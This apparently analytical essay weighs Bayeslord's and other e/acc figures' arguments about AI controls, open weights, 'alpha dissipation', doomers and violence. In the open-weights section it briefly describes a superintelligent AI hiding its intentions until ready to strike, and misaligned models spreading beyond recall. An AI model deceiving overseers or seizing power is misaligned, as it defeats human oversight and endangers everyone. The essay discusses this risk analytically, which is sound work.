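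Bayeslord deserves some credit for this, but had expected effective altruists, not the Trump administration, to bring in the controls. The controls also didn't slow AI much, since the models were back after 19 days. The secrecy is better evidence for Bayeslord's view. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, and a company that can't see the rules depends on the goodwill of officials. A licensing law with published standards and a right of appeal would be more formal and probably harder to abuse.

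### Fisher's theorem and mistakes nobody survives

Jezos and Bayeslord also think central control would slow progress even with good people in charge. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they argue that a society adapts by trying many things at once, and that controllers suppress variety because it makes their job harder. For support they turn to the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In a simple form, when offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly and nothing else changes, it is:

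change in mean fitness = genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness

Fitness here means the number of offspring. Imagine a population in which half the animals carry a variant that gives them 1.2 offspring each and half carry one that gives them 0.8. Mean fitness is 1.0, and the variance is 0.04. In the next generation, the better variant makes up 60% of the population, so mean fitness rises to 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 1.04. The gain of 0.04 equals the variance, as the theorem predicts. If the animals had 1.4 and 0.6 offspring instead, the gain would be 0.16, and if they all had 1.0, there would be no gain.

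The analogy partly holds, although companies don't inherit fitness the way animals do. When firms try different products, customers move to the better ones and the average improves. Verdon gave Andreessen the example of the Covid pandemic, saying that American states had tried different policies and quickly found a good balance, while China had committed to one. That account is generous, given that more than a million people died of Covid in the United States, but a state could at least see that its neighbor was doing better and copy it.

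This argument assumes that failure mostly hurts whoever failed. In the example, the animals with the worse variant leave fewer young, and the rest of the population carries on. The theorem describes selection among variants that coexist. It doesn't apply if one variant can wipe out all the others, and in that case more variety means more chances to lose everything. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each try their own approach to superintelligence, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that kills everyone. If those chances are independent, the probability that nobody causes one is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

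Biologists also distinguish variation among individuals from variation over time. A lineage that grows by half in good years and shrinks by half in bad ones has an average yearly multiplier of 1.0, yet one good year and one bad year together leave it a quarter smaller. A single year with a multiplier of zero ends the lineage, however good the other years were. Verdon conceded that more variance means "more potential for downside", but he didn't distinguish extinction from setbacks that survivors can learn from.

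Bayeslord could fairly reply that a permanent world dictatorship couldn't be undone either. I think that is a strong objection to a world government with total surveillance, but a very weak one to a licensing office that a legislature could close next year.

### Alpha dissipation

Bayeslord's most original argument is about security. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA had just leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Andreessen asked what the leak would change over the next year.

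Bayeslord argued that if companies keep powerful models behind APIs, where customers can send requests but never hold a copy, ordinary people and infrastructure stay weak while a few systems become very strong. That leaves "a lot of alpha" for anyone who builds a strong system for bad purposes. In finance, alpha is the return an investor earns above the market, and it tends to disappear when others copy the trade. Bayeslord wanted the attacker's advantage to disappear in the same way, and called this alpha dissipation. If the models spread, people everywhere adapt, and no attacker finds a world full of unprepared targets. In Bayeslord's view, no central body could upgrade the whole of civilization, so the capabilities have to reach "every corner" of it.

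Bayeslord called the leak a step in that direction but acknowledged that the gain was unclear. Bayeslord predicted that use would spread widely if bigger models soon stopped getting much better, but that power would become more centralized over the next couple of years if more compute kept improving them. The best models of late 2026 are still closed, with open ones some months behind.

By 2025 Bayeslord was stressing who owns AI and what they can charge for it. A post that Reletter lists as "Some thoughts on openness and the great acceleration" begins by rejecting a future of "closed progress, closed models" and monopolized technology. Its opening lines don't mention attackers. Someone worried about monopoly can want open models even if they make security slightly worse.

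Whether open models make security worse depends on how quickly defenders adapt. Attackers could use cheap open models, but keeping models closed doesn't guarantee security either, because people can leak the weights, as someone did with LLaMA, or resell access.

Bayeslord's argument has trouble with the fact that new capabilities spread unevenly. Criminals adopt a new tool as soon as it is profitable, while a hospital may take a year to replace its software. If a fix reaches 99% of 100,000 organizations, an automated attacker can still target the other 1,000. Alpha dissipation may well work in the long run, but attackers could do a lot of damage before defenders catch up.

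If the harm is hacking, society can at least survive that period. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats criminal hacking with open models as a cost, perhaps billions of dollars, that people can bear and deal with as it comes. It takes the opposite view of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. Biological weapons seem closer to a takeover than to hacking, since nobody can patch the human immune system overnight.

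Alpha dissipation would make any one system less likely to overpower the world, because many others would be about as capable and some of them might help stop it. This assumes that people can trust at least some of those systems. If training goes wrong in the same way everywhere, spreading the models produces many untrustworthy systems instead of one, and nobody can recall weights that are already on thousands of hard drives.

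It would also rule out the kind of pause Bostrom likes most, in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. He prefers this kind because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up, so it should appeal to anyone afraid of central control. But it requires a developer to have a lead. Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months, and Bayeslord wants to remove them.

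### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares Bayeslord's fear of concentrated power but not the conclusion. In his essay "My techno-optimism" (November 2023), he proposed d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software with far fewer security holes. He thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses ours, and he put the risk of it causing human extinction at around 10%.

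Buterin would help defenders get ahead, largely with money and engineering, so nobody would need a license to take part. This corrects the weakest part of alpha dissipation, which relies on defenders keeping up by themselves. But many tools serve both attackers and defenders. A model that finds security holes can help the software's owner fix them or help anyone else exploit them, so until they are fixed, it matters a great deal who gets the model first. Giving it to defenders first requires someone to choose those defenders, and Bayeslord would ask who gets to make that choice.

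Buterin accepts that defense may not be enough. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need new signatures each week from several international bodies to keep running. Each signature would cover every chip or none, so the signers couldn't choose whose chips kept running. This largely addresses Verdon's fear of a priesthood that decides who may buy from Nvidia. But a few institutions could still turn off nearly all advanced AI, at what Bayeslord called "the most fragile point in the whole stack".

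## How Bayeslord portrays doomers and decels

Bayeslord also has a theory about why people want AI to slow down. E/acc supporters use "doomer" disparagingly for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction. They use "decel", short for decelerationist, for anyone who wants to slow technology or growth. The speakers in the March 2023 conversations often treat the two groups as one.

Bayeslord's complaint that builders have to answer for imagined catastrophes was part of a wider complaint about culture. According to the notes on diyhpl.us, Bayeslord told Andreessen that anyone trying to design the worst possible culture for improving the world would come up with the present one. Bayeslord traced effective altruism to "protestant guilt", a feeling that your existence is such an imposition on others that you have to make up for it. Bayeslord objected that this is "not fun" and said,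 "I don't want to live that way."

Bayeslord also thought effective altruists had hoped to "take over the western governments", and that they lost much of that hope when Bankman-Fried could no longer give large sums to Democratic campaigns. Bayeslord gave no evidence for this, and in the same answer described effective altruists who could hardly convince regulators that AI mattered.

Others were harsher than Bayeslord. Verdon spoke of a "decel psyop", in which people who don't build anything slow the economy until it becomes a fixed pie they can divide up. He told Grimes the "doomer mind virus" had left some people depressed or suicidal. Masad said rationalists lack discipline in their own lives and want a world government to be their father.

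Andreessen said early humans lived so close to death that any change might kill the group, so we inherited a fear circuit that fires constantly and no optimism circuit to balance it. He also described Lenin as a crank who wrote articles nobody read for 25 years, until the German government sent him to Russia in 1917. He concluded that people should beware of "scribblers" and of governments that back them. His history is loose, since Lenin spent closer to fifteen years abroad and already led a party with thousands of members. His description also fits e/acc in 2023, when powerful people had begun to back its obscure writers and their grand theory of history.

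### Motives and evidence

None of this shows that AI is safe. You might doubt an anxious neighbor who calls to say your kitchen is on fire, but you would still need to check.

A p(doom) is mostly personal judgment that nobody can check, so motives matter more, and it is fair to ask whether fear or guilt has pushed it up. Enthusiasm can also lower it. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Verdon set out to cheer up engineers who were ashamed of their work. According to the other set of notes on diyhpl.us, Bayeslord told Grimes that "We have to remain optimistic, no matter what", because pessimism can be self-fulfilling. That may be good advice for getting through a hard project, but we can't learn anything about the risk from optimism that no evidence could change.

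Verdon's own example favors the people worried about AI. He recalled that the scientists who built the atomic bomb wondered whether it would set the sky on fire, and that "They did the math." The answer was reassuring, but Edward Teller, one of the builders, had raised the possibility, and his colleagues worked through it before the first test, whereas nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

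The claim that people worried about AI oppose growth is often wrong. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with EA, funded much of the early work on AI safety. In 2025 it also announced a $120 million fund to speed up economic growth and scientific progress, partly by making it easier to build housing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks it could well kill everyone, founded a nonprofit that campaigns against the Jones Act, a law that makes shipping between American ports very expensive. He wants faster progress in many areas, but not in making AI more powerful.

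Verdon's claim that decels "aren't builders" also looks less accurate now. Ronacher (2026) notes in *P(doom)* that Amodei published a call for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, and that Altman and Musk both said they wanted to do the same. All three run companies that build the most powerful AI. Their agreement gives some support to the suspicion about power, since a slower race could benefit whoever is already ahead. Masad had predicted that companies would use the doom message to "pull the ladder up". Ronacher, a programmer who shares many of Amodei's concerns, still strongly opposed the post, and worries most about what AI will do to people outside the companies that sell it. But the suspicion doesn't fit Yudkowsky, whose proposed halt would stop the leading companies along with everyone else.

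The charge of guilt has some basis. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, wrote a series of essays called "Replacing Guilt" to persuade readers to stop using guilt as a motive, evidently because he thought many of them did. But he agrees with Bayeslord that guilt is a bad way to live, and he still expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

Doomers show less fear than Andreessen's theory suggests. wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complains that safety researchers sound too calm. Hubinger gave his 10% estimate of the chance of human extinction in the tone of a "fun little factoid", and others hedge such numbers with dry qualifiers. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), a blogger who used to be excited about AI explains, topic by topic, what they used to believe and why they changed their mind. One earlier belief, that automation had eliminated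 99% of the jobs of 1790 without causing mass unemployment, could have come from e/acc. Readers can dispute each step without a theory of the blogger's psychology.

### "Nativism is decel"

The word "decel" was already broad in 2023. Masad attributed the fuss over gas stove safety to a "deceleration mindset", and he talked about decels while complaining that the World Bank and the UN keep poor countries from using basic technology. Bayeslord's 2025 post "Nativism is decel" extended the word to hostility toward immigrants.

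In the post's opening lines, which Reletter reproduces, Bayeslord warns that a society with little or no growth "will eventually consume itself". Bayeslord adds that this can also happen when growth is very uneven or when people merely feel that it has stopped, and compares these people to starving peasants in a breadline. Andreessen similarly said in 2023 that when the economy stagnates, politics becomes a fight over shares of it. On this view, nativists are presumably fighting over shares of an economy that immigrants would help to grow.

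That is a plausible account of some nativism, but it makes "decel" less useful in an argument about AI. Someone can want closed borders and the fastest possible AI. Open Philanthropy has funded work on AI risk and work to let more immigrants in. Bayeslord's word covers both that person and Open Philanthropy, although they disagree about immigration and AI. Calling someone a decel therefore no longer tells a listener what that person thinks about AI, let alone why.

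### The conversation with Grimes

Grimes joined Bayeslord and Verdon in a Twitter Space on March 12, 2023, for what she called "a good natured joust". She described herself as anti-doomer, and her complaint was about how e/acc talked.

She thought that lines about the futility of stopping the train were scaring people at nonprofits into demanding regulation, which e/acc wanted to avoid. She said she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for it. At parties, she kept meeting people who apologized at length and insisted they weren't doomers before daring to say that somebody should understand how the models work. She also found the constant mockery of Yudkowsky mean and probably counterproductive, because it led curious people to read about doom, and far more had been written about doom than about optimism.

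Verdon wouldn't soften his tone. He saw e/acc as a few anonymous underdogs facing a man whom executives at the biggest AI companies listened to, and he thought ridicule could calm people. Bayeslord was more conciliatory, and agreed that builders have a huge responsibility and should consider risks.

Bayeslord then distinguished alignment work, which makes tools more predictable, from what e/acc opposes. Bayeslord objected to chip licenses and to people who use the language of safety to gain power. Bayeslord also objected to sabotaging the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and to hoping that a skirmish over Taiwan would destroy those factories.

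Hardly anyone was publicly proposing sabotage. But 17 days later Yudkowsky wrote in Time that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce an international ban. That is very different from secret attacks on factories, but Bayeslord was right that the argument for stopping AI could lead to attacks on hardware.

E/acc's slogans mostly lose this distinction. Grimes brought up a recent tweet saying the future would be either acceleration or Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, and said panicked people had sent it to her. The notes don't make clear whether Bayeslord or Verdon posted it. That choice leaves out anyone who wants alignment work done and wouldn't mind waiting for it. Bayeslord acknowledged that people conflate words like "alignment", "safety" and "dooming", and that newcomers take them at face value because they lack the background.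 Bayeslord also said the founders had made their real beliefs catchy rather than picking beliefs for being catchy. Even if so, they tend to lose the part about alignment when they shorten the message.

A harder problem is what to do if a new model is ready before the alignment work is. Grimes suggested slowing AI down a little while speeding up human intelligence through better schools, brain-computer interfaces and genetics. Verdon liked the technologies but thought markets should determine how much to put into each. The notes contain no clear answer from Bayeslord. In e/acc's terms, Grimes's proposal made her a decel about AI and an accelerationist about several other technologies, which is roughly Mowshowitz's position too.

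Bayeslord and Grimes both favored interpretability. Henry argues that it is worth doing whether the risk is high or low, since it is one of the few ways to replace guesses with evidence. But he also quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda thinks it can show that a model is misaligned, but that failing to do so "tells us little". A company could therefore do all the alignment work Bayeslord approves of, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether it was safe to continue.

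Grimes also had the best reply to the story about guilt. When Verdon mentioned his unhappy engineers, she said that feeling pain is part of having power, and that they were changing the lives of people who had never consented to it. She didn't think they should stop, only that they shouldn't dismiss the feeling as something pessimists had done to them.

Grimes was also sharp about evidence. When Masad pointed out that Meta's leaked model now ran on a laptop and that "Nothing changed", she answered that about a year had passed between the leak of her home address and the day someone came to her house to try to kill her, while the model had been out for only days.

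### Violence

Andreessen had asked in the earlier Space what could turn the dispute violent. He remembered the years when Ted Kaczynski was mailing bombs to people connected with technology, and said he had not opened physical mail since. Bayeslord said Kaczynski's was "a similar ideology, too". But the ideologies differ in an important way, since Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial society and most people who fear AI want to keep it going.

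Andreessen then argued that people who literally believed the world was ending would do anything. But they would still need to believe that violence would work. Killing a researcher would not stop a laboratory, and it would discredit everyone who wanted it stopped. Yudkowsky has repeatedly rejected violence by individuals for similar reasons.

Bayeslord said, "I disavow any and all physical violence in the name of e/acc." Some people had accused the movement of leaning toward violence, Bayeslord said, but its supporters had no reason to attack anyone because acceleration was already happening. That reason would no longer apply if governments managed to stop AI, which Bayeslord thought possible, but the disavowal is unconditional. If an attack did happen, Bayeslord wanted people to try to understand it and then mostly ignore it, to avoid promoting it.

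### Getting used to ChatGPT

Masad worried in the same conversation that e/acc had nothing as catchy as the story of AI killing everyone. Bayeslord agreed, but expected that using ChatGPT would win many people over. A random American would see it as a handy tool for writing something dull or answering a question, not as an "evil robot with red eyes". People would get used to it, like it and become attached to its comforts. Bayeslord thought this "acceleration beta" was "probably almost enough". In finance, beta measures how much an investment moves with the whole market, so the idea was that e/acc would gain support as AI spread, without having to win many arguments.

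The first half of this prediction has held up well, as more than a billion people now use AI. But an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, "Most adults think AI is developing too fast", found that most American adults hold that view. Both can be true, just as people can love their cars and still want speed limits. Bayeslord seems to have been right that people would use AI and wrong that this would nearly settle the politics. Opinion might have been even more hostile without ChatGPT, and one poll can't rule that out.

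Doomers also don't seem to be the main reason for the hostility. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, dislikes both the AI industry and talk of extinction, which she thinks draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. When wennerberg asked at a book talk by the tech critic Paris Marx why opponents of data centers have so little to do with extinction-risk activists, the audience laughed. This was only one audience, but even completely refuting Yudkowsky's arguments would not have won it over to e/acc.

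Bayeslord's 2025 post on nativism suggests a better explanation for opposition to AI than a mind virus. If people turn against each other when growth is uneven, or feels uneven, they may turn against AI for the same reason. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can still resent the data center being built nearby and wonder who is getting the money.
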